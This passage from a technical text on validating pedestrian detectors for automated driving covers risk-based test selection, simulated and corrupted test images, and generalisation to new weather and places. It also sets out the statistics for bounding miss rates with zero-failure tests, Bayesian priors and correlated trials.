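| Motion blur (0.05) | 10.0% | 9.5% | 11.5% | 10.5% |
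| Miss rate | – | 95.5% | 94.7% | 87.3% |
| Critical failure discovery rate | – | 34.0% | 35.0% | 98.5% |
| Risk-weighted failure discovery | – | 7.56% | 7.21% | 27.81% |

The *critical failure discovery rate* is the share of selected frames that belong to at least one slice and contain a missed pedestrian. The last row also weights each of these frames by its risk score. The miss rates are too high for the detector to be used in a car, but the experiment was about the selection method rather than the detector.

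Most of the rise in the discovery rate from 34% to 98.5% comes from selecting frames that already carry a risk tag, rather than from finding frames in which the detector is much more likely to fail. Only 366 of the 1,000 frames belong to any slice, so a random set of 200 should contain about 73 that could count towards the rate. In the random set, 68 did count, which is about 93% of those eligible. Every frame in the highest-risk set is eligible by construction, so its rate among eligible frames is also 98.5%.

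The tags for occlusion, small pedestrians and crowds depend on what a detector has found, so a frame in which it found nobody cannot receive any of them. If a child behind a parked car is the only person in view and the detector misses her, the frame may end up at the bottom of the ranking. Hüger acknowledges that the tags may fail in the same cases as the tested detector.

He also warns that results from a risk-selected set do not estimate average performance. In his experiment, the miss rate was lower in the supposedly harder set because that set contained more pedestrians and more frames in which the detector had found somebody. The lower rate does not show that the detector performs better in dangerous scenes.

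The protocol also requires testers to report any slice with too little evidence. The 1,000 frames included only two at night and three with glare, and none of the glare frames reached the highest-risk set. Ranking cannot add missing frames, so the team would have to record more in these conditions. Hüger suggests combining three methods: selecting frames by risk, setting quotas for each slice, and keeping a random control set. The random set gives the team an estimate of average performance, provided the original recordings represent ordinary driving.

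### Searching for defects

Sahu and Carlan, whose paper the Safety-Critical Systems Club published, start from the kinds of defect a network might have. They borrow the idea from software testing, where a good test case is one that can reveal a defect at reasonable cost. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a measure of data quality, such as pair coverage, and identify the kind of defect it addresses.
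2. Measure the test set and collect more data if it falls short of the target.
3. Run the network on the new data. If its performance drops, the data have exposed a weakness.
4. Repeat with another measure that addresses a different kind of defect.

Under one definition, a test set is adequate once it uncovers defects of every kind that the safety engineers have identified as critical. In one case study, a network that recognised stop signs missed 3.3% of them on the original images and 32.6% after Sahu and Carlan added artificial snow. Noise designed to fool the network made it report a stop sign in 25.8% of attempts. For a neural network for railways, random noise reduced the mean intersection over union (IoU) from 57.9% to less than 5%.

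A drop in performance does not prove that the new images are a good test, because wrong labels and images too distorted for anybody to recognise also lower the score. Sahu and Carlan therefore want engineers to filter a coverage tool's suggestions by how likely they are in real life, since a suggestion may combine sunshine, snow and a rainbow in one picture. In both case studies they altered existing images instead of collecting new ones, and they leave open whether altered images can replace recorded ones.

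They also used *neuron coverage*, which measures how many of the network's neurons, or combinations of them, the test images have activated. A neuron is a small computing unit that becomes active for some inputs and not for others. The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where testers check that every line of code has run at least once. Unlike a line of code, which has a known purpose, a neuron usually doesn't correspond to any condition in the ODD.

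The stop-sign study is evidence against using neuron coverage to judge whether a test set is adequate. Sahu and Carlan generated images that activated all the missing pairs of neurons, and the network missed 98.3% of the stop signs in them. Coverage was complete, but that does not show whether such images could occur on a road. *Deep Neural Networks and Data for Automated Driving* (Fingscheidt, Gottschalk and Houben, 2022) introduces neuron coverage more favourably, as a way to assess how well trained a network is. It may be useful for that, but a team still needs the ODD to decide which pedestrians are missing from its test set.

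### Simulated test images

A simulator can supply scenes that are too rare or too dangerous to record, such as a child running out from behind a bus in fog. Its labels are exact because the program places every person in the scene. Bernhard adds that real recordings are expensive and become repetitive as more are collected. A tester can also change one thing at a time, for example by replaying the same scene with a pedestrian in a different coat, which is almost impossible on a real street.

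However, a network may respond differently to rendered images than to real ones, even if the rendered images look realistic to a person. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) traces this to differences in the appearance of objects, the environment, the sensor, the background and the composition of the scene. More realistic rendering would address only some of these. For example, better textures won't help if the simulator always places pedestrians upright on clean pavements.

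*How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) measured the gap between simulated and real data for detecting traffic objects with an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of full pictures. The experiment used detectors trained on different mixtures of real data and data from the CARLA simulator. Mean average precision rose by an average of 0.115 per unit increase in the share of real data. If the trend is linear, mean average precision is about 0.115 higher with purely real training data than with purely simulated data. Detectors trained only on simulated data did poorly on real data.

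This gap is substantial but may differ for an ordinary camera. The experiment was also about simulated training data, so it does not show how far a miss rate measured on simulated test images would be from the true one.

To test whether a network relies on the same parts of a scene in real and rendered images, a team needs to run it on matching pairs. *C-DFF* (2026) proposes doing this with KITTI and Virtual KITTI 2, which recreates some of KITTI's street recordings frame by frame. The images must match closely because any misalignment inflates the measured difference. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) uses the same pairs for a steering network and two networks that mark drivable areas and lane lines.

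The pairs of real and rendered images would also be useful for testing a pedestrian detector, and comparing results for each pedestrian would be more informative than comparing averages. Suppose a detector misses 50 of 1,000 pedestrians in the real images and 50 of the same 1,000 in the rendered ones. The miss rates are equal, but if only 10 pedestrians are missed in both, the simulation has predicted just a fifth of the real misses.

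Most simulated scenes have no real counterpart. *A Style-Based Profiling Framework for Quantifying the Synthetic-to-Real Gap* (2025) therefore measures how much a simulated dataset differs from a real one in visual style, which doesn't require paired images. This can help a team choose between simulators, but a network may still miss different objects in simulated and real images that have a similar style.

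Bernhard trained and tested his detector entirely on simulated images and deliberately ignored the gap between simulated and real images, so his failure counts apply only to the simulator. A team could still use his search methods to choose which conditions to test in the real world. If the detector misses crouching people in simulated fog, for example, the team can stage that scene on a closed road and photograph it with the car's own camera.

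## Measuring performance under conditions absent from training

Even inside its operational design domain (ODD), a car can meet conditions that its detector's training images lack, such as snow or a foreign city. To measure the effect of such a condition, a tester compares the detector's scores on two test sets, one that resembles the training images and one that contains the new condition, though the difference between the scores is easy to misread.

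### The generalisation gap

The *generalisation gap* is this difference, and its relative version divides it by the familiar score:

gap = score on familiar test data − score on shifted test data

relative gap = gap / score on familiar test data

For a miss rate, where lower is better, the tester subtracts the other way round.

A weak detector can have a small gap between its performance in training conditions and in new ones. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large set of driving videos, and tested them on ACDC, a dataset of street scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow. The table gives the mean average precision of three of the detectors for cars, buses, trucks and people, at an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.5.

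| Detector | Clear day | Average of fog, rain, snow and night | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 0.682 | 0.509 | 0.172 | 25% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.559 | 0.450 | 0.110 | 20% |
| DETR | 0.280 | 0.192 | 0.088 | 31% |

Mahin and colleagues rank the detectors by the share of clear-weather performance they keep in adverse conditions. They call Faster R-CNN "moderately robust" and YOLO11m "moderately weak", although YOLO11m scored higher on clear days and in each of the four adverse conditions. DETR has the smallest gap between clear-weather and adverse-condition scores because its clear-weather score was the lowest of the three. A report therefore has to give both absolute scores.

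The relative gap also depends on which indicator is used. If recall drops from 99% to 98%, the relative gap is 1%, but the detector misses twice as many people. The two miss rates, 1% and 2%, are more useful for a safety argument.

### Artificial corruptions

The easiest way to get shifted data is to alter the existing test set. A tester adds noise, blur or rendered fog to each image at several strengths, then compares the detector's results on the altered and original images. The labels stay valid because these effects do not move anything in the scene. Each altered image differs from its original only in the added effect.

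Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, turned this into a standard test for detectors. They use 15 corruptions, grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital effects, at five severities each. The main figure is the *mean performance under corruption*:

mPC = sum of the scores for all 15 corruptions at all 5 severities / 75

Dividing mPC by the score on the original images gives the share of performance the detector keeps. This share equals 1 minus the relative gap. Developers must not train on any of the 15 corruptions, but Michaelis and colleagues supply four others for tuning.

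On Cityscapes, the average precision of Faster R-CNN fell from 36.4 to 12.2. To reduce this drop, Michaelis and colleagues gave the training images the textures of randomly chosen paintings, so that the network would rely less on texture, and trained the same detector again.

| Training images | Original test images | Corrupted test images | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33% |
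| Painted | 28.5 | 14.7 | 52% |
| Both | 36.3 | 17.2 | 47% |

The detector trained only on painted images kept the largest share of its performance when images were corrupted. However, the detector trained on both sets is the better choice because it scored higher on both original and corrupted images.

These detectors are now several generations old. In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on open-vocabulary detectors, which learn from images paired with text and can look for any object the user names. Some were much more robust. Three versions of the detector GLEE had the same training but different backbones (the part of the network that first turns an image into features). On pixelated COCO images, they kept 50%, 70% and 84% of their scores. The large version of another detector, YOLO-World, kept only 22%, dropping from 45.4 to 10.1, so a recent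 design evidently does not guarantee robustness.

The share of performance that a detector keeps also depends on the test images. The same detectors kept about 60% of their performance on a collection of datasets called ODinW-13, nearly twice the share they kept on COCO. Only about 10% of the objects in ODinW-13 are smaller than 32 × 32 pixels, compared with about 42% in COCO, and half of its images contain a single object. A pedestrian test set mostly showing people standing alone near the car would likewise make a detector seem to generalise better than it does.

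Severity levels are another weak point of corruption tests. Michaelis and colleagues found that how much a corruption changes the pixels is a poor predictor of how much it harms performance. Fog alters almost the whole image but leaves local structure intact, whereas impulse noise alters only a few pixels and has a drastic effect. "Severity 3" therefore does not mean the same thing for different corruptions, and the average over all 75 settings does not correspond to any mixture of conditions on a real road.

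Fog is easier to relate to the ODD because it can be measured as visibility in metres. Michaelis and colleagues also used Foggy Cityscapes, which adds rendered fog at three densities. By the usual formula, these correspond to visibilities of about 600, 300 and 150 metres. The standard detector's average precision fell from 36.4 without fog to 30.2, 25.1 and 18.7 respectively. It lost almost half its score at a visibility of 150 metres, although a car at city speeds can stop within 50 metres.

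Even good rendering changes only the image. On a real winter day, pedestrians also wear hoods and carry umbrellas, and there may be water on the lens. A corruption test doesn't include these changes unless somebody adds them.

### Real weather and darkness

Tests with real weather avoid the rendering problem. A team records the new condition with the car's own camera, labels the images by the same rules as before, and compares the results with those from clear days on the same streets. This is slow, so researchers usually combine existing datasets instead, as Mahin and colleagues did. The table shows how well YOLO11m, the strongest of their detectors, found people.

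| Condition | Labelled people | Recall | Precision | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 4,242 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Fog | 238 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Rain | 1,826 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Snow | 778 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Night | 829 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.42 |

Precision at night was almost the same as by day, but the miss rate rose from 45% to 64%. The confidence values did not show this increase either. YOLO11m's calibration error was slightly lower at night (0.014) than on clear days (0.021), which is possible because a missed person has no confidence value and so does not count towards the error.

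The average score over all four classes changed differently from the score for people. In fog, YOLO11m's mean average precision rose slightly, from 0.682 to 0.688, so Mahin and colleagues report a drop of 0%, but its average precision for people fell by 10%. The score for buses rose, but the foggy images contained only 23 buses. At night, the overall score fell by 54% and the score for people by 35%. Trucks make up a quarter of the overall score, and their average precision fell by 91%, but this figure is based on 22 trucks. A team with a pedestrian detector should use the score for people rather than the average.

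Mahin and colleagues changed the dataset along with the weather, so their design does not isolate the effect of the environment, although they state that it does. ACDC has different streets, cameras and labels from BDD100K, and some of the drop in performance may come from these differences. The better score for buses in fog also suggests that the datasets differ in more than visibility, since fog is unlikely to make buses easier to find. To separate the effect of the weather from that of the dataset, a tester would need clear daytime images from the same source as the foggy ones.

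Michaelis and colleagues avoided this problem by training and testing within BDD100K. They trained Faster R-CNN on daytime images, and its average precision was 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night. The dataset's weather labels can be misleading, because many images labelled "rainy" show only a wet road. A detector trained in clear weather scored 27.8 on clear images and 27.6 on "rainy" ones, but this small drop is not good evidence that it is robust to rain. The tester has to record how hard it was raining, or at least inspect the images.

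Images of bad weather are also becoming easier to use. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* describes a 2026 pipeline in which a large segmentation model, SAM3, labels real recordings to train a smaller detector. This may well improve the detector, but rain and snow are then no longer absent from its training, so the team needs other conditions to test how well it generalises. If SAM3 also labelled the test images, the miss rate would not include people SAM3 had overlooked.

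### Other datasets, cities and countries

A detector may also fail when the car drives somewhere unlike the place where its training data was recorded. A cross-dataset test checks for this by training a detector on recordings from one place and running it unchanged on recordings from another. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) ran such tests on lidar-based car detectors in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*. A detector trained on KITTI, which was recorded around Karlsruhe, reached a 3D average precision of 11.9 on Waymo's recordings from American cities. The same type of detector trained on Waymo's data reached 85.3. Both figures are for fully visible cars within 30 metres.

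Wang and colleagues traced most of this apparent near-total failure to the size of the cars. The best-selling vehicle in the United States was a pickup about five metres long, while Germany's was a four-metre Volkswagen Golf. If the detector finds an American pickup that is 5 metres long, 2 metres wide and 1.9 metres high, but draws a box of 4 by 1.8 by 1.5 metres inside it, the IoU seen from above is 0.72, which passes the required 0.7. In three dimensions it is 0.57, and the scoring program records a missed car and a false alarm. The KITTI detector scored much better from above, with 45.2, and a simple correction for average car size raised its 3D score by 41.4 points. The detector had often found the car but misjudged where it ended, which calls for a different response than missing the car entirely. Scoring the same output again with a looser matching rule helps to tell the two errors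 apart.

A further complication of cross-dataset tests is that one dataset may be easier than the other. *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (Hasan, Liao et al., 2020) compares pedestrian detectors on CityPersons, recorded in 27 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries, and Caltech, recorded in Los Angeles. The table gives average miss rates, in per cent, for two detectors with the same backbone, tested on people at least 50 pixels tall and mostly visible.

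| Training data | Test data | Cascade R-CNN | BGCNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CityPersons | CityPersons | 11.2 | 8.8 |
| CityPersons | Caltech | 8.8 | 10.2 |
| Caltech | Caltech | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Caltech | CityPersons | 36.5 | 41.4 |

Cascade R-CNN missed a smaller share of people in Los Angeles than in the European cities it had trained on, so its generalisation gap, as defined above, is negative. The gap is negative because Caltech, the Los Angeles dataset, is easier. A version trained in Los Angeles missed only 6.2% of people there, so training elsewhere still raised the miss rate by 2.6 percentage points. A cross-dataset test therefore needs a third figure, the score of a detector trained on data from the new place.

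In the opposite direction, from Caltech to CityPersons, performance worsened by 25.3 points. Hasan and colleagues attribute this to the lack of variety in Caltech, which has only 1,273 different people, compared with over 19,000 in CityPersons. The table also shows that a detector's ranking on familiar data does not always hold on unfamiliar data. BGCNet, designed specifically for pedestrians, won both comparisons on familiar data but lost both on unfamiliar data. Hasan and colleagues suspect that designers have adapted such detectors too closely to the popular benchmarks.

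More recent experiments still find large drops in performance, at least for networks trained from random initial weights. *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) reports that the detector YOLOv7, trained this way on KITTI alone, had a mean average precision of 11.1% on BDD100K, 56.2 percentage points below the in-domain result. Adding more images of the same kind may not help much. *Descriptor* (2026), which presents a dataset of infrared street images, reports that detectors trained on the much larger LLVIP dataset transferred poorly to other datasets.

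Variety in the training data seems to help more, but its benefits can be uneven. Hasan and colleagues trained Cascade R-CNN on CrowdHuman, a collection of web photographs of crowds, and it had a miss rate of 3.4% on Caltech, lower than the version trained on Caltech itself. But its miss rate for heavily occluded people was 32.3%, compared with 28.8% for the version trained on CityPersons. Testing only on clearly visible pedestrians would not reveal this weakness.

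Open competitions now test transfer directly. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026) describes a 2025 competition with one track for 3D detection across platforms. In another track, on driving with language, the final phase included a score for performance on corrupted input. A team can use such competitions to choose a design, but it still has to measure the miss rate on the streets where its vehicles will drive.

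### Objects that nobody labelled

The new element may also be an object rather than the weather or the place. For a pedestrian detector, this could be a person in a form that the training labels did not include, such as somebody on an electric scooter, or something that resembles a person, such as a statue. The detector should find the rider and ignore the statue, so the tester needs to report misses and false alarms separately. If the detector returns no box for a fallen tree, it is working as intended, and another component has to stop the car.

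One way to run such a test is to leave out a known kind of person on purpose. Suppose a team removes every image with a wheelchair user from the training data, trains the detector, and finds that it misses 30% of the wheelchair users in the test set. A second version, trained with those images, misses 8%. The lack of examples accounts for 22 percentage points, and the other 8 show how hard wheelchair users are to detect even for a network that has learned from them. (These numbers are invented.)

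To keep wheelchair users out of the training data, the team must remove every image that contains them, not just their labels. If they stay in the images without boxes, training treats them as background, and the detector may learn to ignore them. Leaving an object unlabelled can therefore have the opposite effect to leaving it out, and many public datasets contain unlabelled objects of this sort. The test also covers only the kinds of object that somebody thought to leave out.

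Good performance on known classes is a poor guide to performance on unknown objects, judging by a competition for segmentation networks. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (2024) reports one score for how well a network labels known classes in difficult images and another for how well it recognises content outside those classes. The two scores were uncorrelated across the submissions (R = −0.05). The organisers combined them with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either score is low.

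Unlike a segmentation network, a detector can give no output for an unknown object, so the correlation might be different for detectors. Until somebody measures it, a team should not assume that a detector that rarely misses ordinary pedestrians will also rarely miss unusual ones.

### Whether pretraining leaves any condition unseen

Developers usually build a detector from a network already trained on a large collection of images, often from the web, and then train it further on their own recordings. If that collection includes foggy streets, a test in fog does not show how the network handles something new, even if the team's own images all come from clear days. Mahin and colleagues do not mention the initial weights among their training settings, so their detectors may already have been trained on images of snow or darkness.

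The winning entry in the BRAVO challenge added a simple output stage to DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model, and trained the combined model on Cityscapes alone (*First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge*, 2024). It clearly outperformed specialised designs on several datasets with unfamiliar conditions. The top two entries in both tracks used large pretrained models, which is good evidence that such models are useful. However, the results do not show whether these models can cope with new conditions or had already learned about the test conditions in pretraining.

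Pathak and colleagues provide some evidence against the simplest explanation, that more pretraining data means more robustness. Across their detectors, the correlation between robustness and the amount of pretraining data was only 0.22 to 0.42, depending on the corruption and the labels, compared with 0.66 to 0.78 for model size. But the number of images is a crude measure of what a network was trained on. A small dataset may contain many more blurred images than a large one, and the study did not check this.

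A network pretrained on a broad web collection has probably seen every common kind of weather. Conditions that are still new to it are more specific, such as drops of water on the particular camera in use or a type of vehicle that came onto the market later. Recording new images does not solve the problem, because a new photograph of fog still shows a condition the network has seen. One possible control is to train a second detector from random weights and run both on the same images. This shows how much the pretraining contributes, although the second detector will usually be worse under all conditions.

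If fog is in the ODD and the team has measured the miss rate in real fog, it matters little where the network learned to handle fog. Pretraining becomes a problem when the team uses the fog result as evidence about other conditions. A detector that does well in fog because it was pretrained on a million foggy photographs may do badly in a dust storm. The report should therefore describe fog as "absent from our own training data" and name any pretraining data the team knows about.

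### Searching for unknown weaknesses

All the tests so far start from a chosen condition, but a team can also start from the detector's errors. The team records attributes of every labelled person, such as height in pixels, visibility, clothing and brightness, and compares the detector's performance across them. If the detector does unusually badly on one group, the team forms a hypothesis about the cause and tests it on new images.

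Engineers in the KI Absicherung project built an interactive tool for the first steps. It links a table of attributes to charts and images. In one example, they plotted each pedestrian's height in the image against the IoU between the network's output and the label. Taller pedestrians generally scored better, but a few tall ones scored poorly. The engineers drew a box around these points to bring up the images, some of which showed people on bicycles. This suggested that the network has trouble with cyclists.

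This was still only a hypothesis. The network may have found every rider but also marked part of the bicycle, which would lower the IoU. The cyclists may also have been in shadow or partly hidden. To test the hypothesis, the team would collect new images of cyclists and pedestrians with similar size, visibility and lighting, and compare the miss rates. If the network missed 12% of the cyclists and 4% of the pedestrians, the bicycle would be a likely cause, but if it missed 5% of both, the team should look for another explanation.

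Such checks are easier in a simulator. In the Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, researchers modified the CARLA simulator to export each scene's attributes along with the images and labels. They trained a segmentation network on this data, then placed a pedestrian at many different positions in the same scene and mapped the IoU for each. The network did better with nearby pedestrians, but the map was not symmetrical, so distance could not be the only factor. Moving the pedestrian to the left also changes the background, perhaps to one with less contrast. The Lamarr Institute warns that a weakness that seems to come from one attribute may come from several acting together.

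In *Safety Analysis of Deep Learning based 2D Pedestrian Detectors*, a master's thesis in cooperation with Volkswagen, Smajić (2022) applied this approach on a larger scale. He examined 21 factors with six detector designs, using synthetic images from KI Absicherung and real ones from CityPersons. From graphs of performance against each factor, he judged that 16 limit performance. The degree of occlusion and weak edges around the person were among the most harmful.

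Some of these 16 defects overlap. The list includes a person's distance, the height of the box and the number of visible pixels, which all change together when somebody walks away from the car. Smajić also judged the graphs by eye, so others might disagree about borderline cases.

Testing many attributes also produces false alarms. Suppose a detector misses 5% of pedestrians in every group, and a team tests it on 20 separate groups of 100 people each. The chance that any one group has a measured miss rate of 10% or more is about 3%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about 44%. A team that reported such a group as a weakness would be mistaking chance for a real effect. Testing pairs of attributes makes the problem worse, since 21 attributes form 210 pairs. At the usual 5% significance level, about ten of these pairs would appear significant even if none had any effect.

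Testing on new data solves most of this problem. The images that suggested the hypothesis cannot also confirm it, but if the team tests 100 new people from the suspect group, the chance of seeing 10% or more again by accident is back to 3%, because there is now only one group to examine. A stricter threshold in the first search would also reduce false alarms, but it would miss some real weaknesses. For a pedestrian detector, it is better to use a lenient threshold in the first search and a strict one in the follow-up, because an overlooked weakness may lead to a death, while a false alarm only adds some labelling work.

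### From known shifts to unknown ones

A detector that has been tested in fog, rain, snow and darkness may still meet conditions that nobody has tested. Michaelis and colleagues argue that its performance on their artificial corruptions helps to predict how it will perform in those conditions, and their results give this some support. Adding images restyled to look like paintings to the training data improved the detector's score on corrupted images, and also helped in real rain, in snow and at night.

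The improvement was much smaller on real images taken at night, however, where average precision rose by only 5%, compared with 41% on corrupted Cityscapes images. Training on painted images alone kept the largest share of performance under corruption but the smallest share at night. Choosing a training method by the share kept under corruption would therefore have selected the worst of the three detectors for night driving, with an average precision of 16.8 instead of 21.5 or 22.5.

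Interpolating between tested conditions is safer than extrapolating beyond them. If a detector works at visibilities of 300 and 150 metres, it will probably work at 200. But interpolation can miss failures that occur only in a narrow range, such as those Bernhard found in simulation with the sun less than one degree above the horizon.

A team can measure how well its detector performs in unfamiliar conditions by leaving one condition out of training at a time and testing on it. For example, it trains on clear weather, fog, rain and snow, tests at night, and then repeats the process with fog, rain and snow left out in turn. Suppose the miss rates for the omitted conditions are 7% in fog, 8% in rain, 9% in snow and 21% at night. The average, about 11%, is not a reliable estimate for the next new condition, because these four were included for being easy to name and record, not sampled at random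 from everything the car might meet. The range is more informative than the average because it shows that the detector can fail badly in a condition it was not trained on.

Such a failure refutes a claim that the detector is robust in general. Good results in all four conditions would support a claim only about those conditions, at the severities tested. For other conditions or severities, the team needs another safeguard, such as a narrower ODD or a monitor that detects unfamiliar images while the car is driving.

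## How much confidence a test result supports

A detector that finds all 100 wheelchair users in a test set may still miss some of them on the road. If its true miss rate were 2%, it would still have a 13% chance of finding all 100. A measured miss rate therefore needs a margin of error, which depends on how many independent trials the test contains.

### An upper limit from a test without misses

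The simplest model treats each encounter with a pedestrian as a trial, in which the detector either finds the person in time or fails. If the true miss rate is p and the encounters are independent, the chance of no misses in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. A team can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below p if a detector with a miss rate of p would pass the same test at most 5% of the time:

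(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, this is roughly 3/p. The table also gives the number of encounters for tests that allow one or two misses.

| Claimed limit on the miss rate | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,000 | about 63,000 |

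The team has to choose a column before the test. Suppose it plans 59 encounters, sees one miss, and then extends the test to 93. A detector with a miss rate of exactly 5% would pass this two-stage test about 7.5% of the time, so the claim of 95% confidence would be false.

A short test also rejects many good detectors. A detector with a true miss rate of 4% meets the camera's 5% threshold from the earlier error budget, but has only a 9% chance of completing 59 encounters without a miss. To give it a 50% chance of passing, the team needs about 1,300 encounters and must raise the number of allowed misses to match.

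In that error budget, the car has to brake for a pedestrian every 500 km, so 59 encounters take about 30,000 km of ordinary driving. Showing that all perception channels together meet the 0.1% target takes 1.5 million km, and showing directly that the car has at most one collision per 10 million km takes about 30 million km without a collision. A team can collect encounters faster on busy streets, but those encounters may be easier or harder than the ones on an average street.

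### The Bayesian version

The 95% above describes how often the test would wrongly pass a bad detector. It isn't the probability that this detector has a miss rate below p. To state that probability, the team needs a *prior*, a distribution that expresses what it believed about the miss rate before the test.

The usual choice is a Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), because it is easy to update. If the detector then misses s people and finds r, the new distribution is

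Beta(a + s, b + r), with mean (a + s) / (a + b + s + r)

Thus a and b work like counts of misses and finds from an earlier test. Beta(1, 1) treats every miss rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With this prior, 298 encounters without a miss, almost the same number as before, give a 95% probability that the miss rate is below 1%.

With a more optimistic prior, much of the confidence in a result can come from the prior rather than the test. With Beta(1, 199), the team needs only 100 encounters to support the same claim. This may be reasonable if the prior is based on a relevant earlier test of the same network. If it is based on the previous version of the network, that evidence may no longer apply after retraining, so the team should also report the result with the flat prior.

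### Why frames are not separate trials

Both calculations assume independent trials, but video frames are not independent. Consecutive frames are almost identical, so most add little information. Suppose a team records 100 encounters, each lasting three seconds at ten frames per second, and the detector finds the pedestrian in all 3,000 frames. The formula gives an upper limit of 0.1% if the team enters the number of frames, but 3% if it enters the number of encounters.

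A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how much they add:

effective number of trials = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the number of frames, m is the number per encounter, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two frames from the same encounter. The 3,000 frames are equivalent to about 194 independent frames when ρ is 0.5, and to 100 when ρ is 1.

The correlation between errors depends on what causes them. Salay and colleagues treat localisation errors caused by rain or snow as independent of one another while the precipitation lasts, because the interference varies from frame to frame. But if an oncoming car's surface reflects poorly, the same error recurs in every frame.

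Counting encounters avoids most of this problem but requires rules for when an encounter starts, when it ends and what counts as a failure. For the pedestrian detector, an encounter could start when the person comes within range and end at the last moment the car can still stop. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) adopts the stopped-car scenario from Salay and colleagues, including its limit of 14 consecutive misses, and counts only misses within a region of interest. Under a rule based on that limit, an encounter with eight misses followed by steady detection would be a success, and one with fourteen misses in a row would be a failure.

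Encounters can depend on one another too. Fog at a crossing affects the detection of everyone there, and a smear on the lens affects a whole drive. A team can allow for this by repeatedly drawing whole drives at random from its data, with replacement, recalculating the miss rate each time and reporting how much it varies. This requires many drives, because resampling only a few cannot show what other drives would have been like.

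A small doubt about whether encounters are independent can greatly reduce the confidence a test result supports. Suppose a detector is either good, with a miss rate of 0.1%, or bad, with a miss rate of 5%, and the team initially considers both equally likely. After 299 independent encounters without a miss, the probability that the detector is bad is about one in 3.4 million. If there is a 5% chance that the encounters are so alike that they amount to a single trial, that probability rises to about 6%.

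In this example, one miss would be reassuring because it would rule out the possibility that all the encounters amounted to a single trial, in which case the detector would have missed either everybody or nobody. The probability that the detector is bad would then fall to about one in 65,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds more generally that a system with no failures can inspire less confidence than one with some. It also finds that assuming independence has little or no effect in some assessments but too great an effect to ignore in others.

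Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, calculate limits that account for doubt about whether tests are independent. They apply these limits to a nuclear power plant's protection system that has shown no failures in testing, and conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. A team testing a detector could use the same approach, but it would have to express its doubt as a number.

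### CUBICS and the pooled average

A single miss rate for all conditions is misleading even if the trials are independent. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) therefore keeps a separate estimate for each situation, such as rain at night. The method is intended for ordinary test data and for evidence from *shadow mode*, in which a network runs in a vehicle without influencing the driving.

They express each estimate in *subjective logic*, a way of calculating with probabilities that keeps track of how much evidence supports them. For r people found and s people missed, the formulas are

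belief = r / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

expected recall = belief + base rate × uncertainty

The base rate is the recall that the team would assume without any data. With a base rate of 0.5, the method is equivalent to updating a flat Beta(1, 1) prior. If the car's weather estimate is uncertain, the method splits each result between the possible situations according to their probabilities. For example, a miss when rain is 80% likely adds 0.8 of a miss to the rainy situation and 0.2 to the dry one.

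Herd and colleagues first checked the method on simulated data with eight situations and known failure rates. After 5,000 simulated trials, the estimates had converged on the true rates, with wider distributions for the rare situations. The simulation drew each result from a fixed failure rate for its situation, so it confirms the arithmetic but does not test whether real misses also occur at a fixed rate in each situation.

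They then trained YOLOv12-Large, a recent object detector, on street images from BDD100K, starting from weights pretrained on COCO. They tested it on the dataset's 10,000 validation images, which are labelled by weather and time of day. The table gives their results for detecting people. The intervals in the last column come from the Beta distribution, assuming each person is an independent trial.

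| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 | 0.647–0.659 |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 | 0.636–0.664 |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 | 0.531–0.630 |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.10–0.44 |

The pooled recall of 0.653 gives almost no information about recall in fog, even though it comes from 24,650 people and looks very precise. If the detector had missed all 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk, the pooled recall would have dropped by only 0.0002. The absolute values are harder to interpret because Herd and colleagues do not state the confidence cut-off or the required IoU, and either could change them considerably.

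The expected recall in fog is 0.25, which is too low for a pedestrian detector by ordinary standards. The interval is wide, but its upper end is still well below the recall on a clear day. Herd and colleagues nevertheless use fog as their example of a situation where recall appears adequate and only the uncertainty is high. Their proposal to restrict driving in such conditions or collect more data is sensible whether the problem is low recall or high uncertainty.

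Even this wide interval may be too narrow. People in the same image share its fog, light and camera settings, so the 22 people may amount to far fewer independent trials. If they were equivalent to only nine trials, with two detections, the usual exact interval for recall would run from 3% to 60%. To calculate a proper interval, the team needs to know how many images and drives the 22 people came from.

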